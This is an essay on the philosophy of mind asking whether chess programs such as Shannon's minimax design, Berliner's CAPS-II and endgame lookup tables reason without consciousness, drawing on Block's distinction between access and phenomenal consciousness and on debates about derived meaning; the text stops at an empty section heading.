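# Reasoning without consciousness: does a chess program reason?

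## What is being asked about reasoning, consciousness and chess programs

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether something that has no experiences can reason. Chess programs are a convenient test case because anyone can inspect how they work and because people ordinarily choose chess moves by reasoning. Suppose a program is playing White. Its king is on the first rank, trapped behind its own pawns, and its rook could leave that rank to capture an undefended black pawn. If the rook did so, a black rook could move to the first rank and give checkmate. The program generates the capture and the black reply, scores the result as lost, and instead advances one of the pawns in front of the king, which gives the king a way out.

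The mate was a reason not to take the pawn. A beginner who never noticed the mate, but left the pawn alone because captures make him nervous, would have acted in line with that reason without having it. A strong player would have had the reason and acted on it. Unlike the beginner's move, the program's move depends on the mate, since the same program captures the pawn if the black rook is taken off the board. But presumably the program experienced nothing when it found the mate, and its designers decided what it should aim at and what its numbers stand for. Did it have a reason, or did it only behave as if it had one?

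People who argue about whether a chess program can reason without consciousness often conflate three claims. The possibility claim is that reasoning can occur without consciousness. The machine claim is that some existing machine reasons although it is not conscious. The chess claim is that a chess program is such a machine. The chess claim implies the other two, but neither of the earlier claims implies a later one. For example, good evidence that people draw inferences without awareness would support the possibility claim but not the chess claim.

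One can therefore consistently accept the possibility claim and deny the chess claim. *Searle*, a set of course notes on the philosopher John Searle from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, treats a chess computer as too simple to have mental states of its own. It contrasts this with the functionalist view that a sophisticated enough program would have them just by running. A functionalist, for example, could agree about the chess computer and still expect some richer program to reason without experience. "A computer could not be intelligent" does not follow directly from "a computer would not be conscious". The University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI*, a set of undated lecture notes, allows that inference only to someone with a separate argument that intelligence requires consciousness, and adds that nobody has yet produced a compelling one. This puts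 the burden of proof on those who draw the inference, but does not prove them wrong.

The idea that reasoning might be mechanical is much older than the computer. René Descartes argued in 1637 that machines could never have reason. A clock keeps time more exactly than a person can, but each part of a machine suits one kind of action, whereas reason serves on every occasion, so some failure would always reveal that a machine lacked it. Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Reason and Science*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), held that reason is nothing but "reckoning", the adding and subtracting of names. He did not propose building a reasoning machine, however. He held that names mark and signify thoughts, and he denied reason even to children who cannot yet speak. Geoffrey Jefferson gave a well-known statement of the objection from consciousness in a 1949 lecture, saying that no machine would equal a brain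 until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing (1950) answered that on the strictest reading of this demand, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. He noted that people instead follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that one must solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think. His reply concerns evidence for thought, and it challenges the use of felt emotion as a test, but it does not show that thought without feeling is possible.

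### Reasoning, arguments and choices

An argument is a set of propositions, some of which are premises and one of which is the conclusion. The Liverpool notes give this example: Tim is a bat or John is a human; Tim is not a bat; therefore John is a human. The argument is valid whether or not anybody thinks it. Reasoning, by contrast, is a process that happens at a particular time, in which a thinker or system moves from some representations to others, or to a choice. An inference is a single step of that kind. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly.

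The example about Tim also shows how little machinery is needed to get from premises to conclusion. A device could detect a string of the form "P or Q", followed by a string of the form "not-P", and print whatever stood in the place of Q. Its output would always follow from the two inputs, and it would need no information about bats. This works because the validity of the argument depends on the shape of its sentences, and a machine can respond to shapes. Everyone can agree that the device produces valid arguments, but there is a dispute about whether the device itself infers anything or just shuffles marks that only its users can read as an inference.

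Philosophers disagree about what inference is. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection edited by Anders Nes and Timothy Chan describes two conceptions among its contributors. For some, inference is a process, conscious or unconscious, that leads from representing one set of propositions to representing a logically related set. Others take it to be the accomplishment of a conscious subject who understands how the premises bear on the conclusion. The process conception is the better starting point, because the other requires consciousness and so rules out the chess program without examining how it works. But anyone who adopts the process conception must explain what distinguishes a step of reasoning from one state merely following another, since a thought about rain may follow a thought about one's aunt without any inference. One proposal is the taking condition, on which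 the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion partly for that reason.

Theoretical reasoning ends in a view about how things are, and practical reasoning ends in a choice about what to do. Choosing a move is practical. It may include theoretical reasoning, such as the calculation that a capture allows mate (if the program reasons at all), but it also requires an aim. The fact that a capture allows mate counts against the capture only for a player who is trying not to be mated. In a children's variant where the loser wins, the same fact would count in favor of the capture.

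A program that reasons about moves must therefore contain something that functions as an aim. It has a designed-in goal, which is an outcome that its makers built it to bring about and that shapes which actions it selects. In many chess programs this goal operates through an evaluation function, a rule that scores how good a position is for one side, together with minimax search, which picks the move that leads to the highest score if the opponent makes the best replies. Such a goal explains the program's moves, but it is harder to say whether it gives the program a reason or whether the only reasons involved belong to the people who wrote the program.

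### Two senses of "conscious"

The philosopher Ned Block drew the most widely used distinction between senses of "conscious". *Confusion about consciousness* (Block 1995) uses "phenomenal consciousness" to mean experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity, and that one can only point to it with rough synonyms and examples, which for him are seeing, hearing, being in pain and also thinking and wanting.

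Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action, whether or not anyone experiences it. A person who can tell a stranger that the shop closes at six, and plan the afternoon accordingly, has access to that fact. Block requires the content of the state to be poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He does not treat speech as essential, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees could have access consciousness.

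Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness usually occur together, but Block describes cases in which one seems to occur without the other. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block holds that this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The opposite case builds on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess correctly whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. On Block's account, these patients have neither experience nor access. A thirsty patient, for example, will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself to guess, so that the information pops into his thoughts and he can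 use it as he likes, although he still says he sees nothing. The state of his visual system would then be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious.

As far as Block knows, nobody like this exists, and he offers the case only to show that the idea is coherent. It gives the possibility claim limited support, because the superblindsighter is an ordinary conscious person who has conscious thoughts about the line, and only the source of those thoughts lacks experience. Block's example of a reasoner with no experience at all is a robot that performs the same computations as a person but feels nothing. He thinks such a robot is conceivable but concedes that this is very controversial. By contrast, Clark argues in *Access and Qualia* that in at least one kind of case, one cannot conceive of the experience being absent once the facts about access are in place.

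The distinction matters for chess programs because Block defines access consciousness partly by readiness for use in reasoning. If "consciousness" meant access, "reasoning without consciousness" would be close to a contradiction, and anyone who credited the program with access consciousness would be assuming that it reasons. The more substantive question is whether reasoning needs experience, so "consciousness" without a qualifier here means experience. The program's lack of experience is an assumption, though a common one. Block makes the same assumption about ordinary laptops, even though they can scan their own internal states.

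### Whole thinkers, their parts, and borrowed meaning

A personal process is something the whole thinker does, such as recognising a famous painting. A subpersonal process happens in a part of the thinker, as when the early visual system works out depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this distinction to a 1969 book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

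The encyclopedia gives good reasons not to treat "personal" as another word for "conscious". Most people believe that oranges are not green without ever having considered the matter. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", but few of them could state the rule. Both the belief and the ability belong to the person, perhaps because they are integrated with what the person does. If integration is what counts, a whole chess program, rather than its move generator or scoring routine, might be the sort of thing that has a personal level. Many cognitive scientists would accept that, since by "person" they mean little more than an individual cognitive system. Philosophers who reserve the word for rational, reflective agents whom others can hold responsible would exclude the program, along with infants and animals.

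The remaining distinction is about meaning, which philosophers call intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Signposts and printed words are about things too, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy they seem to owe this to the minds that produce them. A signpost has derived meaning, only because someone designed it or interprets it that way. Most people would suppose that a traveller's thought that the village lies to the left has original meaning, because it is about the village without anybody having to interpret it.

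Chess programs look like signposts in this respect. When a player says that the computer wants to take the bishop, the computer has, according to the Edwardsville notes, at most a meaning that depends on its programmers. Turing separated errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, such as typing out a false equation, and said that errors of conclusion can arise only when some meaning is attached to the machine's output. By that standard, a program that scores a lost position as won has made an error of conclusion, and we would want it to be capable of such errors if its scores are to count as representations. But Turing did not say who has to attach the meaning, and if it is always a human being, the score may be an error only from the human's point of view.

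Some philosophers doubt this contrast. Dennett has written of the "myth" of original intentionality and appears to argue that people have only the derived kind. If he is right, and a program cannot reason because its meaning is derived, then its human opponent cannot reason either. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's discussion does not show that the contents of thoughts are derived.

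### How reasoning might depend on consciousness

Someone who says that reasoning requires consciousness could mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the rest untouched.

Reasoning might depend on consciousness by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke regarded consciousness as essential to thought, while his contemporary Leibniz may have allowed for some unconscious thought. A definition like Locke's excludes the chess program, but it doesn't explain what the program does when it scores the capture as lost. Whatever we call that process, we can still ask how much it has in common with what a player does.

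A more substantial view is that reasoning needs meaning and meaning needs consciousness. The best-known version is Searle's Connection Principle, which Block describes in *Consciousness and accessibility* as the claim that unconscious mental states must in principle be accessible to consciousness. The principle allows a person to infer something without being aware of it, provided that the states involved could become conscious. A machine without consciousness could not meet this condition, however well it played chess. On this view, a single inference can be unconscious, but a reasoner cannot lack consciousness altogether, which is another reason to define "reasoning without consciousness" precisely.

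Or consciousness might matter to justification and responsibility. Chess players call a person careless for allowing a mate in one, but they treat the same mistake by a program as a fault to be fixed. One could hold that only a conscious thinker can be justified in a conclusion or answerable for it, and that genuine reasoning requires a thinker who can answer for it. Both claims need defending. Responsibility plausibly requires reflection, but a further argument is needed to show that reflection requires experience. And someone might accept that the program is answerable for nothing and still describe how it gets from a position to a move as reasoning.

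Finally, reasoning might depend on consciousness only because of how human brains happen to work. Block warns against reading too much into blindsight as evidence for this. Patients who lose visual experience also lose most of their ability to use what their eyes take in, but the loss of access to that information is enough to explain why they do not reach for a glass in their blind field. He does think that experience may have a function in people, and he compares it to the water in a hydraulic computer. Draining the water stops the computer, but an electrical computer could carry out the same operations without water. If human reasoning depends on experience in this way, people could not reason without it, but a chess program still might. However, Block thinks too little is known about phenomenal consciousness to judge whether a substitute could perform the same function.

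## A program with hand-written goals and evaluation rules

The mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives a technical design for a chess program, and his *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950) explains it for readers of Scientific American. He did not turn the design into a working program, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) it shaped fifty years of game engines. A person chooses and writes every goal and rule in a program of this kind, so we can go through it piece by piece and ask whether what it does amounts to reasoning.

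Shannon chose chess partly because people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking. He wrote that if a machine played skilfully, people would have to either admit that mechanised thinking is possible or narrow their concept of thinking.

### From the board to a move

The design first represents the board as numbers. A pawn is 1, a knight 2, a bishop 3, a rook 4, a queen 5 and a king 6. These numbers are only labels and don't measure how much a piece is worth. White's pieces have positive numbers, Black's have negative ones, and an empty square is 0. Sixty-four numbers describe where the pieces are, and one more records whose turn it is. The design records a move as the square a piece leaves, the square it reaches and a third number for pawn promotion, so a knight's move from square 01 to square 22 is 01, 22, 0.

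Each kind of piece has a subprogram that lists its available moves. The bishop's subprogram checks the next square along a diagonal. If the square is empty, it lists the move and checks the square beyond. If an enemy piece is there, it lists the capture and goes to the next diagonal. If a friendly piece is there, or the board ends, it goes to the next diagonal without listing a move. Another subprogram runs the appropriate subprogram for every piece of the side to move and removes any move that would leave that side's king in check.

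The program tests a move by changing its stored numbers to match the resulting position, without moving the real pieces. Shannon describes this as making a move "mentally" (the quotation marks are his). From the new position, the program can list the opponent's replies, then its own answers to each reply, and so on. These sequences form a tree of possible games that grows very quickly. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one complete game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

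The program must therefore stop early and estimate who is doing better. Without such an estimate, it could still play legal chess by picking moves at random, but Shannon played a few games against that strategy and usually checkmated it within four or five moves. Turing also separated legal play from good play. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes how, in 1953, he split the question of whether a machine could play chess into several, starting with whether it could follow the rules, for instance by playing random legal moves.

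The estimate comes from the evaluation function. Shannon offers one as an illustration, which in compact notation reads:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The P in f(P) is the position. On the right-hand side, K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, three kinds of pawn that are hard to defend. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 if White has a queen and Black has none. A positive total favours White. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and all else is equal, the score is +2.

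Some of these weights come from old chess lore, while 0.5 and 0.1 are Shannon's own rough guesses. Both sides always have a king in a real game, but Shannon gave the king a weight of 200, more than everything else combined, so that the formula would include the goal of the game, checkmate. Later hand-written programs kept many of the same terms. For example, *Evaluation function*, a documentation page from the GNU free-software project, lists material, mobility and a penalty for poor pawn shelter around the king.

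Minimax search then carries the scores back from the ends of the tree to its root, which is the current position on the board. Shannon illustrates it with three possible moves for White and three replies to each, for nine final positions. Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the move that guarantees +1. In a deeper tree, the program takes the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is to move, working back to the current position. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this pairing of look-ahead with a scoring rule the "search-eval architecture" and finds it in all the early game-playing programs it surveys.

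### A capture that depends on the price of a queen

Suppose the program is playing White, material is equal, and each side has a queen. White's queen can take a knight, but a black pawn could then take the queen. White could instead make a quiet move that leaves it with slightly more mobility than Black. Black has two replies to each of these moves. To keep the sums simple, this example ignores mobility after the capture.

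| White's move | Black's reply | Score if a queen is worth 9 | Score if a queen is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Pawn takes queen | −6 | +1 |
| Queen takes knight | Another move | +3 | +3 |
| Quiet move | Reply that limits White's pieces | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Quiet move | Any other reply | +0.5 | +0.5 |

With Shannon's weights, the capture wins a knight worth 3 and then loses a queen worth 9, so its worst outcome is −6. The quiet move's worst outcome is +0.2, so the program plays it.

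If the queen's weight is changed from 9 to 2 and nothing else changes, the program takes the knight. The scores after the quiet move stay the same, because both sides still have a queen and the two weights cancel out. The worst outcome of the capture rises to 3 − 2 = +1. The decision flips when the queen's weight falls below 2.8, because losing the queen for a knight then scores higher than the quiet move's +0.2.

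The program that undervalues its queen plays terrible chess, but its mistakes follow a pattern. In similar positions it will also give up its queen for a bishop or a rook, though not for a single pawn, since that would leave its score at −1. Shannon described a harmless version of this effect, writing that changing a few coefficients can change the machine's style, for instance by giving more weight to positional weaknesses.

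Two other changes would make the program capture even with the queen valued at 9. If the black pawn were gone, the list of replies would contain no recapture. If the search stopped immediately after White's move, the capture would score +3, because the program would have counted the knight but not the loss of the queen. Shannon warned about this and said the formula makes sense only in fairly quiet positions, not halfway through an exchange. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, made the more general point in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that anything the evaluation cannot detect at the end of the search does not exist as far as the program is concerned. So the recapture can influence the choice only if the program represents it, and it counts as bad only because of the queen's weight.

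### Goals as working parts

Shannon's formula combines every aim into a single total, but in 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation designed a program that kept the aims separate. *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, from the Computer History Museum, describes the program as combining search procedures with rules of thumb from chess strategy, which reduced the number of moves it had to explore.

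In this program, king safety, material balance and control of the centre each had a separate module, which could propose moves and test moves proposed by other modules. For example, the centre-control module might propose advancing a pawn. The material module would then check whether the advance lost the pawn, and the king-safety module would check whether it exposed the king. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1988), a reprint of Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1958 paper, also describes a program closer to Shannon's design. That program looked two moves ahead for each side, added measures of material and mobility, and combined the results by minimax.

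The modular design makes it easier to say why the program moved as it did. If someone explains that it advanced the pawn to control the centre, the explanation identifies the module that proposed the advance. One can also break Shannon's total into its terms and find that mobility made the difference. But in his simplest design, mobility doesn't affect which moves the program examines.

Shannon suggested a program that would represent the position more explicitly. It would store facts such as that a bishop pins a knight, or that a rook cannot leave the back rank because of a threatened mate. The second fact decided the earlier example of the undefended pawn. The simple design does not store this fact as a single item. The program finds the mate again each time it searches, and afterwards keeps only a score.

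Berliner's CAPS-II, a program from the 1970s, stored many such facts. Berliner (1975) explains in *A Representation and Some Mechanisms for a Problem Solving Chess Program* that it held each position as 1,040 words of data, a word being a fixed-size unit of computer memory. The lowest level of data listed possible moves. Above that, the data recorded relations between pieces and squares, such as a rook that would attack a certain square if an enemy piece were not in the way. The program used these relations to work out how safe each piece was and sorted the pieces into five categories, ranging from those the opponent could capture for their full value to those that could withstand a further attack.

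The program also recorded what each piece was doing. If it relied on a knight to guard a square, it stored the knight, the duty and the square together. These records helped it judge sacrifices. Suppose a move puts a piece where an enemy knight can take it, but the knight also guards a rook. If the knight takes the piece, the opponent may then lose the rook. CAPS-II gave the move credit for overloading the knight, and could reject a sacrifice with no such effect without searching it further.

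Goals in CAPS-II controlled the search directly. At each position in the tree, the program was in one of six goal states, and it considered only moves that suited that state. In the aggressive state, for instance, it looked for double attacks and for moves against pieces with little room to escape. When it was well ahead in material, it looked for moves that would protect the lead. If a line turned out badly but the last move had not caused the problem, it used a description of what had gone wrong to look for a remedy.

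CAPS-II was nevertheless a poor player. Berliner reported that it regularly searched to 10 ply (a ply is one move by one side), while the best programs of the time searched to 5. It solved some problems with long solutions but failed others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it lacked the strategic knowledge to play a whole game well. So a program can represent more of the reasons a chess player would give and still play worse than one that represents fewer. Playing strength is therefore a bad measure of how much reasoning a program does.

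### The argument that such a program reasons

These programs suggest an argument for the chess claim:

1. The program has a designed-in goal, which sets what counts as a better or worse outcome.
2. Its data structures represent the current position and positions that could follow from it.
3. Its evaluation principles make some of the represented facts count for a move and others count against it.
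4. Its choice depends on those contents, so a change in them can change the move.
5. None of this mentions experience.

If satisfying the first four premises is enough for practical reasoning, then the program reasons whether or not it is conscious.

The premise about goals is easy to accept if it means only that the program's design serves a purpose. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reports Simon's thesis that artificial things are as they are only because goals or purposes have moulded them to their environment. The king's weight of 200 fits this thesis well, since nobody could explain it without mentioning checkmate. Whether the goal belongs to the program or only to its designers is a further question.

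According to the premise about representation, the stored numbers stand for pieces and squares, and can do so wrongly. If a fault puts a 5, the code for a queen, where White's bishop stands, the program will list queen moves for the bishop. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) adds that a human and a machine playing the same game must follow concepts that are in some way equivalent, although a programmer has to reduce the human concepts to their simplest form.

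A critic will object that the computer only manipulates numbers, which people interpret as chess. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) argues that this confuses different levels of description. The same physical object can be a machine that adds numbers and a machine that plays chess, and neither description is the only correct one. He says that explaining its play requires mentioning its "internal reasoning processes", and that there seems to be a definite answer about which ones it went through on a given occasion. This is a good reply to the claim that the computer only manipulates numbers. But Haugeland also says that chess, logic and mathematics are all equally meaningless when considered purely as formal systems, as rules for moving tokens. He has shown that people need the chess description to explain the program's play, but a critic can accept that and still say that the numbers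 have only derived meaning.

The premise about evaluation matters most. A program that picks moves at random can satisfy the premise about representation, since it stores the board and may even construct the position after each move to check that the move is legal. But losing a queen doesn't count for or against any move it considers. The evaluation function makes the recapture relevant to choosing a move, where otherwise it would be just another fact about the tree. Chess programs also differ most in their evaluation. In *Searching for Chess*, Marsland names move generation, search and evaluation as their three main components and says that evaluation, together with the handling of unsettled positions, makes each program's play unique.

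But "count for a move" could mean only that a fact raises a number which leads the program to select the move, or it could mean that the fact is a reason for the program. Anyone can confirm the first by reading the code, but the conclusion seems to need the second.

The defender can point out that the facts the program uses combine and outweigh one another much as reasons do. Shannon describes a position in which his machine would give up a rook and then its queen to give mate on the third move. The loss of the queen still counts 9 points against that line, but checkmate outweighs it. In the earlier example nothing outweighs the loss, so the program keeps its queen. A fixed reflex against losing the queen would treat the two positions alike. So it is reasonable to say that the program weighs considerations, but not yet that it takes them to be considerations, as the taking condition may require.

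The designers chose the weights, but they need never have thought about the position in question, so they may not have done all the reasoning in advance. Shannon noted that a designer who knew the rules could work out the machine's move, but would need several weeks to do what the machine did in a few minutes. He thought the machine might win if both had equal time. The rules can also be poor. As Haugeland puts it, a machine can infallibly follow quite fallible rules, so it can blunder at chess without malfunctioning. The designers are responsible for the policy, but this particular capture is first evaluated when the program runs.

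The fifth premise is the easiest to overrate, because a description can leave out something the process depends on. A recipe may never mention air, but the gas flame still needs it. Here, though, one can inspect the steps. One of Shannon's sample orders compares the numbers in two memory boxes, and the result determines which order comes next. If the machine has no experiences, as most people assume, orders like this one work without them. A critic who thinks consciousness is necessary must therefore argue either that the numbers do not really represent anything without it, or that the first four premises are not enough for reasoning. The critic cannot just say that the program would choose differently if it were conscious.

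### Would a thermostat reason too?

If these premises are enough to show that a chess program reasons, they may also show that a thermostat does. A thermostat has a designed-in goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. The bend of a metal strip inside it represents the temperature, and misrepresents it when sunlight falls on the strip. A low reading counts in favour of heating, and the thermostat's behaviour depends on the reading. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat reasons, so perhaps the argument fails to show that a chess program does.

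The thermostat does not satisfy the second premise, which requires states that represent what could follow. Its strip represents the present temperature, but nothing in it represents how warm the room would be in an hour with the heating on or off, so it has no alternatives to compare. Shannon's program constructs a position that is not on the board, scores it, and compares the score with that of another such position. It can reject the capture because a recapture would follow, even though that recapture never takes place.

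This difference is relevant because a choice involves settling between options, but a slightly better heating controller would do that too. Suppose a controller stores estimates of how quickly a house warms and cools. It predicts the temperature at 7 a.m. if the boiler starts at five or at six, and picks six if the house will still be warm enough. This device represents two possible futures and chooses between them according to a goal.

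The defender should probably accept that the controller reasons in a very limited way. Saying this of the thermostat seemed absurd because the thermostat only reacts, and the controller does more than react. But accepting it means that practical reasoning, in the sense the argument supports, requires very little, and that a device could do it without understanding anything about houses or warmth. Anyone who finds this too generous has to name a further requirement that ordinary people meet and the chess program doesn't. Requiring more facts or a deeper search would not help, because the chess program can have plenty of both.

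The reply also applies only to choices. A person can draw the conclusion in the earlier argument about Tim and John without comparing alternatives. Comparison can therefore be part of what makes the program's selection of a move count as reasoning, even though not all reasoning involves it.

### Reasoning and search

Some people would go further and say that reasoning is searching. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who evaluate language models, defines reasoning as a search for a connection between two sets of concepts through a chain of intermediate concepts. It cites John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to bring in other ideas as it "searches" for their agreement or disagreement. The guide uses his account of the steps without his view that thought requires consciousness.

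In the guide's formal version, a system starts from an input x and passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on until a test shows that it has reached its goal. Both its choice of the next step and when it stops must depend on the states it has reached so far, so having many steps is not enough.

Shannon's simplest program, which he called type A, does badly by this standard. It examines every line to the same depth and then stops, even if one of the kings is in check. Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than sixteen minutes a move at one evaluation per microsecond. Shannon's improved design, type B, adds two rules. One continues each line until the position is settled, with a minimum of two moves and a maximum of perhaps ten. A position is unsettled if, for instance, a piece is under attack by a less valuable one. The other rule rates how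 promising each move is, so that the program follows checks and captures further than ordinary moves. A type B program thus decides where to look next and when to stop partly from the positions it has reached. The limit of ten moves still conflicts with the guide's view that search cannot have a fixed limit on steps, but people can also calculate only so far.

It would be odd, however, if this difference settled whether a program reasons. In the earlier example, a program using alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut that CAPS-II also used, might examine the quiet move first and calculate that it guarantees +0.2. If it then examines the capture and finds that the recapture leaves −6, it can drop the capture at once, since Black's other replies cannot make the capture's worst outcome any better than −6. Unlike a program without the shortcut, it adapts its search to what it has found, but both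 programs reject the capture because of the recapture. Adaptive search matters a great deal to what problems a system can solve, which is the guide's subject, but less to whether the system had something like a reason for its move.

Search alone is also too broad to define reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues list looking for a file on a computer as an example of search. Their full definition also requires a chain of concepts. To cover the choice of a chess move, it would have to add that some of what the search finds counts for or against the options.

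The essay *Reasoning is not search* takes the opposite view and supports it with a chess game its author played online. Playing Black, short of time and behind in material, the author wanted to move a rook out of the way of a bishop that was aiming at the white king's defences. Most rook moves would have let White give check with the queen and then block the attack with a bishop. Only three avoided this, and the author chose one that sacrificed the rook. A few moves later, the author needed a check that White could not block. One way of blocking relied on support from the white queen. Only one rook move cut off that support, and it led to mate. The author was struck by how little tree search this took. On this account, the author chose moves by finding constraints that a good move had to satisfy and then finding the move that satisfied them.

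The essay relies on one player's memory of a win some months earlier, which is weak evidence about how people reason in general. Better evidence that people search much less than machines comes from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. Shannon reports a typical case in which the master examined 16 lines of play and 44 positions in total. That is far fewer than a billion, but it is still search. The player in the essay also looked a short way ahead when he considered what White would do after particular rook moves.

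A commenter objected that a program with good alpha-beta pruning may not need to search much of a tree either. The author replied that such programs still search far more than people do, because people narrow their options by using structure that is specific to the problem and may be entirely new. CAPS-II is a partial counterexample. It used the duties of particular pieces, and descriptions of what had gone wrong, to decide which moves to consider, and Berliner reported that its trees had only 1.5 to 3 branches at each point. But he had written all the relevant kinds of relation into the program beforehand, so CAPS-II could detect an overloaded knight without being able to come up with the idea of overloading. Shannon had described the same limitation, noting that a person can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, whereas a programmer has to spell out every condition and exception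 for the machine.

That is a good reason to deny that a hand-written program reasons as flexibly as a person, but a weaker reason to deny that it reasons at all, because the argument from goals, representations and evaluation does not define reasoning as search. "Do not allow White to block the attack" is also a represented fact that counts against some moves but not others. A player who begins with that constraint and a program that discovers the block by trying each move use different methods, but both choices depend on what White could do next.

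## An endgame database that plays perfectly by lookup

A program like Shannon's works out its move once the position is on the board. In the endgame, when few pieces are left, a program can look up its move instead. Someone computes the best move in every possible endgame position beforehand and stores the results in a table. The program then only has to find the current position and play the move listed beside it. If the table is correct, the program never throws away a win or a draw.

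A table for king and pawn against king needs only 98,304 entries, according to *From Chinese Room to Human Window* (van Emden and Vellino, 2010), which takes the figure from a 1977 publication by M. R. B. Clarke. That is 24 × 64 × 64, with 24 squares for the pawn (counting mirror images once) and 64 for each king. Around the same time, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a table of about 4 million entries for king and queen against king and rook.

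Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, gives the number of distinct legal seven-piece positions as 423,836,835,667,331. The tables took five months to compute and take up 18.4 terabytes. In one position, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. For eight pieces, Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set covering about 1.3% of the legal positions and says a complete set is "not on the horizon".

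Computers build these tables backwards, starting with the positions in which one side is in checkmate. A position is won for the side to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. Applying these two rules repeatedly finds all the won and lost positions, and the rest are draws. This is minimax search run from the end of the game.

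### Four ways to play the same ending

Van Emden and Vellino compare four kinds of program that can all play queen against rook perfectly. Pure lookup uses the most memory and hardly any processing. Full tree search stores little more than the rules of chess, but it needs much more processing because it follows every line to the end of the game.

Another kind of program compresses the table into rules. For each move, its designers collect all the positions in which the table recommends that move, and use machine learning to find features that distinguish those positions from the rest. A rule such as "if the position has these features, play this move" then replaces many table entries. The program has to check for the features, but it needs much less memory.

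The remaining kind shortens the search. A chess expert divides the ending into stages, each with a subgoal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program uses rules to choose a subgoal that suits the position, then searches only far enough to reach it. If every position offered ten moves, searching 20 half-moves ahead would produce 10²⁰ lines, while four searches of five half-moves would produce 400,000 in total.

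Memory and processing both cost money, and van Emden and Vellino argue that the cheapest computer able to play the ending would use one of the two intermediate methods, so using concepts would save money. They concede that this holds only in an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computer can store the whole queen-against-rook table. But neither pure lookup nor exhaustive search is feasible for the full game of chess. They cite an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal positions, which would take up 10⁵¹ bytes at ten bytes each, and Shannon's calculation had already ruled out searching every line to the end. So nobody can dismiss a strong program's play in the middle of a game as pure lookup.

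### Michie's human window

The British computer scientist Donald Michie asked which of these programs a person could follow. He required that a person be able both to understand why the method works and to carry it out. Full tree search meets only the first requirement, since nobody can keep so many lines in mind. A lookup table meets only the second, since anyone could use a printed copy like a telephone directory, but the entries don't show why a move is good. Michie called the range of methods that meet both requirements the "human window". Van Emden and Vellino place the programs that use rules and subgoals there.

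Thompson's table showed that perfect play can be far beyond what people understand. Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, describes its presentation at a conference in Toronto in 1977. In an earlier account, quoted by van Emden and Vellino, he says that two strong players tried to win with the queen while the table defended with the rook. One was Berliner, a former world correspondence champion who wrote CAPS-II. The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every starting position, and masters could ordinarily do so against human opponents, but both players failed repeatedly. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Neither Thompson nor his program could supply these, because the table contained no "ideas, concepts, themes, goals and the like". *Can we solve chess one day* (2010) gives a position in which White can force mate in 99 moves, starting with a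 quiet king move that neither of its authors understood.

Michie's concern was practical. In the 1970s, the Hoogovens steel company put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept human operators to override it. The operators could not understand what the mill was doing. At first they intervened when they shouldn't have, and after learning to stand back, they failed to intervene when needed.

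Whether people can follow a program is a different question from whether it reasons. A full tree search is too long for a person to carry out, but it still rejects moves because of what would follow. However, the programs inside the window do show what would make an explanation in terms of reasons true. The statement "the program moved its queen to drive the king to the edge" can correctly describe a program that selected that subgoal. For the lookup program, the same statement at best describes why the move is good, because that subgoal played no part in selecting it.

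### The same behaviour from different processes

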